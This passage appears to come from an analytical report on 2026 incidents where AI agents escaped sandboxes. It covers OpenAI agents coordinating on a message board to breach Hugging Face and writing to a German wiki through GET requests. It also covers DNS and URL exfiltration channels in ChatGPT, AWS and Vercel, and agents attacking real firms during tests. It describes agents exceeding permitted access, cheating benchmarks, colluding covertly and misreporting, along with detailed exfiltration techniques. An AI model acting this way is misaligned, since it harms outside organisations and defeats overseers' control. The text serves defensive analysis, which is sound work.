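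This last episode triggered the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence.

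### An outside check

Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. ExploitGym runs had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority did not use the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Redwood Research's version of the review, 533 agents were active on the board as the attack spread, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack.

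The review confirms the message board and the attack from raw records, including about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. It does not confirm everything in OpenAI's report, because the reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July and so did not examine the earlier training incidents. They also did not assess OpenAI's repairs. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

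Hugging Face's evidence is independent in a different way, because the company collected records of more than 17,000 events on its own systems before OpenAI came forward. The matching credentials and server name make the basic route hard to doubt. The evidence for the number of missed warnings and the details of the repairs comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

### Why agents looked for a way out

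ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. According to OpenAI, these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

> (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Part of this gap may reflect time, since an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that cannot solve it keeps working and posting. But METR also concluded from reading the transcripts that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks in which the specified flaw could not be exploited, something ExploitGym's developers had not intended.

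The longer OpenAI let a model work on a task, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and find the message board. Training had also encouraged such probing, since agents in some training tasks earned a reward after getting around their environment's limits. OpenAI found that probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. That model had also trained during the weeks when the board and the unintended internet access existed.

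After reaching the internet, agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about the benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR and Redwood Research think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark was scored, more than to get its answers. In either case, nobody had told them to steal data from Hugging Face.

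Ordinary work can also lead an agent to test a boundary, as in the spreadsheet task of 8 May, which involved no hacking benchmark. If a dead link or a missing permission keeps an agent from finishing a routine request by permitted means, and the agent rarely gives up, it will start trying whatever else it can reach.

### Removing the route

OpenAI first removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. Its new rules, enforced by technical controls, bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. These workloads may use a cached internet service where a task needs one. Their code must run in virtual machines, behind separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines it runs on. OpenAI set out to test these protections regularly with its own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*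 (2026) reports that the company also reduced standing privileges, and that in August many workloads were still on hold pending upgrades to their environments.

Only the ban on transitive access addresses the cause. Virtual machines make it harder for an agent to break out of its container, but an agent can use a relay without breaking out. A second network layer helps when the first has a fault, but it would not help if both layers listed Artifactory as an approved destination, because both would then allow the same traffic.

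To enforce the ban, OpenAI also has to know what every permitted service can itself contact, which is the purpose of reachability mapping. In training guidelines released on 29 September, the company recommended attacking every service a model could reach, including the internet cache, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

By then another agent, a model in training, had already reached the internet on 20 September through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns hostnames into addresses. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026) reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*,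 a Chinese news report.

Detection was much faster in September than in July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, more than 11 days passed between the first outside access through the rebuilt server and the alert that exposed the break-in. The automatic stop, however, did not work as expected in September, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reports.

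OpenAI then ended live internet access in frontier training, and its models now work with stored copies of web pages and simulated online environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report, says the decision followed exercises in which teams of OpenAI's agents tried to escape their sandboxes and exposed a series of weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet and says the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

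Cutting off the cluster is a stronger repair than fixing the server because it removes the second connection in the chain, so it doesn't require every intermediary to be free of flaws. But it only controls what crosses the cluster's boundary. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July were OpenAI's own, and keeping agents away from such data still depends on controls inside the company.

### What a better prompt changes

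The agents in July ran without several safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, because the tests were meant to measure the models' full ability. They had only a light, general system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with its production system prompt and harness, the software around the model. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's report attributes this to the ChatGPT harness in one place and to the harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. It does not give the underlying rates, and it says the tendency "can" drop this far without saying how often it does.

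A hundredfold reduction would be valuable, but its effect depends heavily on the rate before the change. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of attacking, then

> P(at least one attacks) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a group of 20,000 agents, for example, if one in a hundred would attack, cutting that rate a hundredfold still leaves an 86% chance that at least one does. If the original rate were one in ten thousand, the same cut would lower the chance from 86% to 2%.

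The optimistic end of that range has some support. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined after reading other agents' messages, so few may have been inclined to start on their own. With the production prompt, perhaps no agent would have revived the board in July. But one agent was enough to find the 14 login tokens and share them with the rest.

The prompt affects how often agents try the route, but Artifactory would have relayed their requests whatever the prompt said. To find out what a model can do at its worst, an organisation also has to test it without some of these safeguards, and the boundary matters most during those tests.

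OpenAI reports good results from monitoring as well. When it replayed the July activity with its new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today. The replay is a favourable test because OpenAI had already studied this incident closely and used it to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. The September escape is better evidence, since nobody knew about it in advance.

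### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

An agent can also extend its access through another program without a network connection, by leaving a file for that program to find. In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven cases of coding agents getting past their boundaries. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes these cases, which involved four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

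These products generally let an agent write inside the project folder and protect the rest of the computer. That seems safe if project files are just text that people read. But a project folder also contains settings that determine which programs a code editor starts, and sometimes the programs themselves. In one case, Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, looked in the project folder for a copy of Python and ran it to identify it. The agent was allowed to alter that copy. The sequence was:

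```
agent             writes          file in the project folder
trusted program   reads or runs   that file, outside the sandbox
----------------------------------------------------------------
agent             influences      the rest of the computer
```

In this sequence, the trusted program, not the agent, performs the forbidden action, using rights the agent does not have. Hugging Face's servers did much the same when they processed the agents' datasets. Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, makes this connection in a column for SC Media and argues that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output.

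Four of the seven cases follow this pattern closely. The other three are related but different:

- Codex treated a command as safe because of its name, although the same command could write files or start other programs when given certain options.
- Three of the products let agents contact Docker, a service running outside the sandbox with far more rights than the agent.
- Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

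The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* therefore slightly overstates the findings, since the sandbox's own rules were at fault in the last of these cases. Pillar claims that in "almost every case" the agent did not need to break the sandbox directly. The company sells software that monitors this kind of handover. Its researchers set out to find escapes, so the cases show that the routes existed but not how often agents take them unprompted.

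Pillar says the vendors have fixed five of the seven. Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower priority because it considered them hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing a hidden instruction. That is a fair estimate of the risk from outsiders, but it leaves out the possibility that an agent whose task is blocked looks for such a route itself, as OpenAI's agents did with no attacker involved.

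Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and requiring approval when an agent changes a file that can start other software. They also want products to record whether a person or an agent wrote each file. Most development tools treat both kinds of file alike because they were designed when people wrote nearly all of a project's settings.

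## A read-only rule that allowed writing: OpenAI agents on a German wiki

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not permitted to access the internet. Earlier that year, OpenAI had given other agents read-only access to the live web for research tasks. Between May and July, these agents still left about 18,000 posts on public wikis, where they passed each other answers. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that had received only 20 other edits in a decade. The main account is *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), by four outside researchers who came across the posts in late August.

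### Reading with GET and writing with POST

To load a page, a browser sends the server a GET request containing the page's address. To submit a comment or an order, it normally sends a POST request, which also carries the new content. The HTTP standard defines both methods and classes GET as "safe", meaning that a GET request is only for reading and the website should not change anything as a result. Search engines rely on this when they follow millions of unfamiliar links.

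Allowing GET and refusing POST therefore looks like a way to let an agent read the web without writing to it. OpenAI appears to have done this, but it has not published the rule. Outsiders reconstructed it mainly from the messages the agents left.

The division between GET and POST is "a convention, not a rule enforced anywhere", though, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*. The program behind each site decides what a request does. DSEWiki runs on a descendant of UseModWiki, whose version 1.0 dates from 2003. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, traced the fault to an old software library that combines instructions from a web address with those from a submitted form. The wiki then acts on an instruction to edit without checking how it arrived. An agent could therefore change a page by fetching an address that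 contained the instruction and the new text, and OpenAI's filter treated this as an ordinary GET request.

| | Changes nothing on the site | Changes something on the site |
|---|---|---|
| GET | Opening an article | Saving a page on DSEWiki |
| POST | Querying some data dashboards | Submitting a comment |

OpenAI wanted to allow the requests in the left-hand column, but its rule allowed those in the top row. The rule also blocked some harmless reading. One question required a figure to two decimal places, which a public dashboard supplied only in response to a POST request. Some agents got POST requests through anyway, because OpenAI's proxy exempted a class of hostnames without checking that a name in that class was genuine.

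### Timed questions and shared answers

Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, about public statistics such as wages or smoking rates, a task that had nothing to do with hacking. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a 43-minute break in which it could prepare without knowing what would come next, and about a minute for each remaining question. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, found time limits as short as 13 seconds in the agents' messages.

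Many agents received the same questions at different times, so those ahead could give answers to those behind. One posted a figure for Nevada, and about 20 minutes later another reported getting the same question and answering it instantly. The statistics were public, but the agents weren't supposed to have each other's answers.

According to Von Arx and colleagues, the agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and reached DSEWiki on 24 May. They began by posting lists of useful links. On 16 June they started messaging each other directly, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next week. In some of these edits, agents stored compressed parts of a dataset on US colleges across several wiki pages. They could have stored a confidential file in the same way.

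A moderator of the wiki noticed the activity on 2 June, 19 days before anyone from OpenAI appears in the site's logs. Cornelißen writes that, at the peak, the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day by hand while agents added about 400. One agent worked out that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

### Separate sandboxes with a web in common

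Two agents can communicate without any connection between their sandboxes whenever one can write to a place that the other can read, so the wiki served as a storage channel in Lampson's sense. It also broke noninterference between the agents, because without the first agent's post, the second would have had to look up the Nevada figure itself.

The agents that left notes on OpenAI's package server communicated in much the same way, but OpenAI owned that server and wiped the notes when rebuilding it. OpenAI had no such control over a public wiki. Strangers can edit the wiki too, so agents that trust messages there are exposed to prompt injection from anyone who finds the page.

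Monitoring each agent separately may not reveal such an exchange, because a single request that saves a few words looks harmless. The pattern becomes clear only when someone compares what several agents have written and read.

### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues looked for other traces of agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of software accept changes through GET requests. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, it listed UseModWiki. OpenAI could have asked a model the same question before relying on the read-only rule.

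The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems and worked from the wiki's public edit history and server logs. These contain more than 3,700 names that agents gave themselves. About half refer to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Of roughly 17,000 apparent agent edits on DSEWiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. Better evidence is that, within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. That points to OpenAI's models, but an OpenAI customer could have been running them.

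Von Arx and colleagues ruled out a customer as the source partly because activity on that scale, over about six weeks, would have been expensive for anyone outside an AI company. They also found visits from addresses registered to OpenAI. Those visits began on 21 June, and the agents stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. The timing suggests that OpenAI intervened, though the logs don't record why the activity ended.

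The researchers could not see the agents' private reasoning and do not know whether the tasks were for training or testing. Some deleted pages are lost. The total of 18,000 posts on six wikis is the researchers' own count, and the data outsiders can download contain 14,666 edits, according to Cornelißen. It is also unclear how so many agents settled on one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where earlier ones had succeeded, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

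### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

Before publication, OpenAI told the news agency Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. OpenAI rejected one academic's description of the activity as attempted hacking and said the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face. Von Arx and colleagues also think the two incidents involved different agents, since those on the wiki had web access by design. Citing unnamed insiders, Reuters had reported that efforts to widen OpenAI's own investigation met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

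On 5 September, the day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement. OpenAI said it had considered the incident a case of misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, similar to cases it had already published. It added that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, OpenAI did not comment on the details of the agents' actions.

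OpenAI had already described agents using the internet in unintended ways. But those earlier cases would not have helped the owner of an old wiki, or another company with a GET-only rule, unless they revealed this particular route. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki, said in September that OpenAI had not been in touch. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

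Later that month, OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework. One describes another unwanted write to the web. A model had used Python to answer a question about large lakes but also needed a web page to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, according to Financial Express's *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

### Traces on other sites

Within days of the first report, other researchers found similar messages elsewhere by searching for the same usernames, strings of data and obscure statistical questions. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six sets of investigators. The investigators they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten further sites, and individual counts included 18 and 23. The sites included text-sharing services, a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher, and link shorteners at two universities.

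The evidence for these sites is weaker. Axios reports in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* that most finds are only a handful of posts and that volunteers have not traced most of the sites to any company.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and published the results in October as *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It believes OpenAI's agents made edits there, almost all in areas set aside for testing. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to make it fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to use the foundation's public note-taking tool as a proxy. Either tool could have given them transitive access, as Artifactory did. The foundation found no sign that agents had coordinated on its sites or compromised its systems or data.

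Even the agents' reading may have done some harm. They sent Wikimedia millions of automated requests, which the foundation thinks may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May.

### A policy about effects and a check on form

OpenAI's policy concerned what a request does, while its filter looked only at what kind of request it was:

```
policy:  the request changes nothing that others can read
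check:   the request is a GET request
```

The check enforces the policy only if GET requests change nothing readable on any site the agent can reach. An agent with access to the whole web can reach many sites that nobody at OpenAI had looked at, and a single site where a GET request does make such a change is enough to break the policy.

A site can also follow the standard and still carry messages. Suppose an agent sends this request to an ordinary website:

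```
GET /no-such-page/nevada-20369
```

The page does not exist, so the server returns "not found" and changes no articles. But most servers log the addresses that visitors request, so the Nevada figure is now in the log, where anyone with access can read it.

Something similar happened at Vanderbilt University, which publishes statistics on visits to its links. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, writing their queries for FBI crime data into a log that anyone could see. The crime data was public, but the log also exposed a user's access key, which should have stayed private.

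A filter could reject addresses that appear to contain data, but an agent can communicate without putting any text of its own in an address. Suppose it can fetch pages only from an approved list of 1,000. Its choice of page still conveys up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits to someone who can see the visits. Two fetches in a known order allow 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 combinations, enough to encode any five-digit number.

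To enforce the policy by effect, OpenAI would need to know what each request does on someone else's server, and it usually cannot find out. The practical alternative is to keep the agent's requests off live sites, as OpenAI later did in frontier training by giving its models stored copies of web pages. Those copies have to be collected before the task begins, because a cache that fetches missing pages on demand would send out the address the agent chose, including any message in it. The server that holds the copies must also prevent agents from seeing each other's requests, or they could use it to exchange messages.

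Stored copies of web pages suit training and testing, where the developer can choose the questions in advance. An agent that must check today's train times needs the live web, and even its search queries send information out. An organisation can keep restricted data out of such an agent's sessions, or it can accept a small leak, as Lampson suggested for covert channels, and limit how many requests the agent may send.

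## Exits left in closed code sandboxes: OpenAI, Amazon and Vercel

An organisation that wants an agent to send nothing out can cut off the agent's web access. OpenAI and Amazon both offered environments where an AI system could run code on a customer's files but could not open an internet connection. But programs inside could still look up website addresses, and outside researchers showed that these lookups alone could send data out. Vercel, which rents out sandboxes for agents' code, lets customers block such lookups or limit them to approved sites. In October 2026, researchers reported getting data out of its sandbox through a server on the approved list.

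### How a name lookup sends data out

To find the numerical address behind a name such as example.com, a program uses the domain name system (DNS). It normally leaves this work to a resolver, a server that the network's operator provides. Suppose a program in a sandbox looks up `7391.example.com`:

1. The program sends the name to the resolver.
2. The resolver has no stored answer, so it finds out which server the owner of example.com has chosen to handle names in that domain.
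3. The resolver sends the full name to that server.
4. The owner's server records the name and returns an address.

The owner of example.com now has the number 7391, although the program never connected to any outside machine. The owner didn't have to set up that name in advance, because the server can reply to any name ending in example.com. The reply can also carry data back into the sandbox, because the owner chooses the address it contains, and that address doesn't have to belong to a real machine.

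A rule against outside connections doesn't block this covert channel, to use Lampson's term, because the program contacts only the resolver. The resolver gives the program transitive access, much as the package server did at OpenAI. But agents there had to exploit flaws in the package server to reach the internet, whereas a resolver normally forwards names to strangers' servers.

### ChatGPT's code environment

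ChatGPT can run Python code in a container, for example to analyse an uploaded spreadsheet. OpenAI described this environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests. Direct requests did fail, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that DNS lookups, which are indirect requests, still worked. It also reports that one malicious prompt was enough to make ChatGPT leak the rest of a conversation through these lookups.

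An attacker could publish such a prompt as a productivity tip or a trick for unlocking paid features, and wait for people to paste it in. The attacker could also hide it in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions and files. Builders of custom GPTs aren't supposed to see what users type into them. Check Point Research built one that acted as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded laboratory results, described symptoms and received an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment.

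OpenAI had a safeguard for custom GPTs that call outside services through a feature called Actions: a dialog shows the user where the data is going and lets them decide whether to allow it. The dialog didn't appear in the demonstration because the data didn't leave through an Action. According to Check Point Research, the model also assumed that its code environment could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer to resist or raise with the user. When the test user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. A model's answer to that question is poor evidence, since the model generally can't see what the network does with a lookup.

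The researchers could also use the channel to send commands into the container and read the results on their own server. Neither the commands nor the results appeared in the conversation or passed through the model's safety checks.

A security company staged this attack as a demonstration, and no real patients' data was stolen. OpenAI confirmed the problem, said it had already found the underlying fault itself, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, more than a month before the researchers published. On 20 September 2026, seven months after that fix, a DNS misconfiguration let an OpenAI model in training reach the internet from a different environment. OpenAI already knew that DNS lookups were a danger, but each environment has its own settings that someone has to get right.

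### Amazon's sandbox mode

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar tool, AgentCore Code Interpreter, to companies that build their own agents. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode gives full internet access, and VPC mode connects the tool to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally advertised the third mode, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in sandbox mode could still look up public domain names. BeyondTrust used these lookups and their replies as a two-way channel to read invented customer records and passwords from storage in its own test account.

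AWS left lookups on because customers wanted their code to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service, which programs find by name. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same route. The team noticed that the sandbox held an address for uploading logs to S3 and reasoned that lookups of Amazon's own names must work. It then looked up google.com, which also worked, so lookups of outside names could leave the sandbox even though connections to Google were blocked.

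BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, but told the researchers on 17 November that it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors". In December, AWS decided to change its documentation to promise only "limited external network access" instead of fixing the problem. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that it had enabled lookups to support S3. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April, seven and a half months after the first report.

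The new wording was accurate and would have helped customers choosing a mode for the first time, but it did little for those who had chosen sandbox mode under the old promise and had no reason to reread the manual.

That promise probably also put more data at risk. The code interpreter's role, a set of permissions, determines which of the customer's data it can read. According to Unit 42, customers often give a sandboxed interpreter powerful roles that they would never give one with internet access. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's own starter kit could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account and every password in its secrets store. An attacker would still have needed to get code into the interpreter, but a prompt injection in an uploaded file could do that.

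Each session ran in a Firecracker virtual machine, the type that GPT-5.6-Cyber failed to escape in Trail of Bits' test. The lookups passed through without any attack on the virtual machine.

AWS recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation, but a private network does not close this route by itself. Mikhalev (2026), in *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, tested an AWS private network with no internet connection. Programs in it could still look up example.com, because every such network comes with a resolver that handles public names. The lookups stopped only when a DNS firewall, which filters the names the resolver will accept, blocked them. Customers can use AWS's DNS firewall to control lookups in VPC mode, but they have to set it up.

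### How long a leak takes

A lookup carries very little data, so one might hope that a limit on lookups would make the channel harmless. Whether it does depends on what there is to steal:

> time to leak = size of the data ÷ (bits per lookup × lookups per second)

BeyondTrust fit up to 60 characters of data into each lookup. Its encoding used 64 different characters, so each character carried log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and a lookup carried up to 60 × 6 = 360 bits, or 45 bytes. The table applies that figure to four hypothetical targets, first at ten lookups a second and then with a limit of one a minute.

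| Data | Size | Lookups needed | At 10 a second | At 1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password of 16 characters | 16 bytes | 1 | Under a second | Under a minute |
| Summary of 3,000 characters | 3 kilobytes | 67 | 7 seconds | About an hour |
| Customer list | 10 megabytes | 222,000 | 6 hours | 5 months |
| Database | 1 gigabyte | 22 million | 26 days | 42 years |

The limit makes copying the database impractical but does not protect the password, which fits into a single lookup. An attacker who has an AI model inside the sandbox may not need the database. In the doctor demonstration, the model had already picked out the patient's name and a short assessment as worth stealing.

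A short password can also expose an entire database, because whoever has it may be able to log in and copy the data over an ordinary connection. A rate limit on lookups would not slow that copying.

For larger leaks, a limit mainly gives defenders more time to notice. OpenAI's monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag the September escape. In that time, a program making ten lookups a second could send out 9,000 lookups of 45 bytes each, or about 405 kilobytes. At one lookup a minute, it could send 675 bytes, about a short paragraph of text. The benefit shrinks if the limit applies to each sandbox separately. A thousand sandboxes, each making one lookup a minute, could together send out the gigabyte in about 15 days instead of the 42 years one sandbox would need.

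A strict limit on lookups would also break ordinary work, since loading a single web page can require a dozen. A resolver that refuses every name the task doesn't need is a better control. If it accepts only names that Amazon's own servers handle, for example, an outsider's server never receives a lookup, however many the program makes. S3 may still be an exit, because anyone can rent storage there, so the customer also has to restrict which storage areas the code can write to.

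### An approved server as courier

Writing for Vercel, Tuttle (2026) warned in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that code needs only "one network path that the security model failed to account for". Tuttle's examples included a resolver left on in a disconnected environment, as at AWS, and a trusted package service turned into a relay, as at OpenAI.

Vercel's firewall runs outside the virtual machine, where the agent's code cannot change it. When a program opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the hostname that the program sends unencrypted at the start and compares it with the customer's allowlist. It applies the same list to lookups. According to Vercel's documentation, *Sandbox firewall*, the "deny-all" setting blocks all traffic, including lookups. But if a customer lists only numerical address ranges, lookups remain unrestricted, even if every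 range is on a private network. This leaves the same exit as Amazon's sandbox mode. The default setting allows all traffic.

Like Claude Code's proxy, Vercel's firewall by default relies on the hostname that the program supplies. Vercel documents how a program can exploit this by naming an approved host when it opens the connection and a different one inside the encrypted traffic. If the same servers host both sites and accept the mismatch, the request can reach a site the customer never approved. Customers can prevent this for a particular domain by having the firewall decrypt traffic to it and correct the name.

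The security start-up AIR then found another route, reported on 13 October in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). It uses digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. In AIR's demonstration, code in the sandbox sent a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server sent the attacker's server a request containing the data. This was probably possible because certificates can contain web addresses where a recipient can check them.

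The firewall could detect only that the agent had contacted an approved server. OpenAI owned its package server and could remove it, but Vercel doesn't run the servers on its customers' lists and cannot change how they check certificates. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Smalley received no immediate comment from Vercel, so the public account comes from AIR. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the route in a real attack but could not rule it out. The danger to a customer depends on whether any server on its list handles certificates this way.

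Hoffman said the flaw appeared to be longstanding. If so, it was probably there in August, when Vercel offered hackers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox. Vercel said it assumed for that challenge that the code inside is fully hostile, which is the right assumption for an agent that may be following an attacker's instructions. Two weeks of paid attacks did not lead to a fix for this flaw.

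The deny-all setting would stop the leak, since it leaves no approved server to carry the data. For an agent that has to call outside services, Vercel's firewall can also keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox by adding them to a request after it leaves, so the agent can't leak them through any exit it finds. The files it has to read for its task remain exposed.

### Data hidden in web addresses

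An agent that is allowed to load web pages can also leak data through the addresses it requests, since websites log them. For example, a prompt injection can make a chatbot display an image from `example.com/picture?note=7391`. The user's program then requests the image without the user clicking on anything.

The security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red reported this problem in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft, which had the same problem in Bing Chat, generally stopped images from loading that May. OpenAI added a first check in December, but the researcher later found ways around it and found that it was missing from the macOS and iOS apps.

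Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes the defence OpenAI eventually settled on. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records their addresses. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address or the user has typed it into the conversation. An address the model has just made up, with a user's secret in it, will almost certainly fail this test, because the crawler had no access to the secret.

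OpenAI thus approves individual addresses. Approving whole sites would be simpler, but data could still leak through trusted sites. Many well-known sites redirect visitors to an address given in the link, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. Some also let strangers publish material or see visitor statistics, as Vanderbilt University's link service did. A list of trusted sites short enough for someone to check would also exclude most of the web, and users would soon click through the resulting warnings.

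As with any list of approved pages, the model can still leak information by choosing which known addresses to load. An attacker can publish 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the crawler to record them. A prompt injection can then tell the model to spell out a secret by loading one page per character. Embrace The Red described this trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper. Each load carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits, about a seventieth of what BeyondTrust fitted into a lookup. A 3,000-character summary would take about 3,000 page loads instead of 67 lookups, which is slow and easy to notice, but a 16-character password of lower-case letters and digits would take only 16 loads.

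Doubling the number of pages gives the attacker only one more bit per load, so extra pages help little unless the secret has few possible values. With 10,000 known pages, one for every four-digit PIN, a single load reveals the PIN.

Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from loading the same address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit never reaches the attacker's server. With 36 pages and no repeats, a whole session could leak at most log₂ 36! ≈ 138 bits. Requests may also arrive out of order, and an attacker who could tell only which pages the agent had loaded would get at most 36 bits. An attacker with a larger website would get more, so the rule is most useful alongside a limit on the number of pages.

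The defence works only where OpenAI's developers apply it, and they had already missed two apps. It also covers only the loading of web addresses. When Check Point tested ChatGPT, OpenAI was already preventing the search tool from putting sensitive chat content into web addresses, but the code environment could still send that content to an outside server by looking up a domain name, without loading a page.

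## Security tests connected to real systems: Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

The code sandboxes at OpenAI and Amazon at least blocked ordinary connections. In several security tests in 2026, agents could reach the internet without breaking or bypassing anything, and some used that access to break into real companies. Three failures led to these cases and a related one in Australia: testers relied on a boundary that was never in place, they stated a limit only in words, or nobody was watching for a breach.

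### An open connection at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company, builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access and reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

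All four happened in exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither knew.

| Claude model | Runs | What the agent reached | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Outside organisations' systems | Could not abort its task, then broke in |
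| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 outside machines and a security company's database | Maintained that it was all simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Realised that it was real and stopped |

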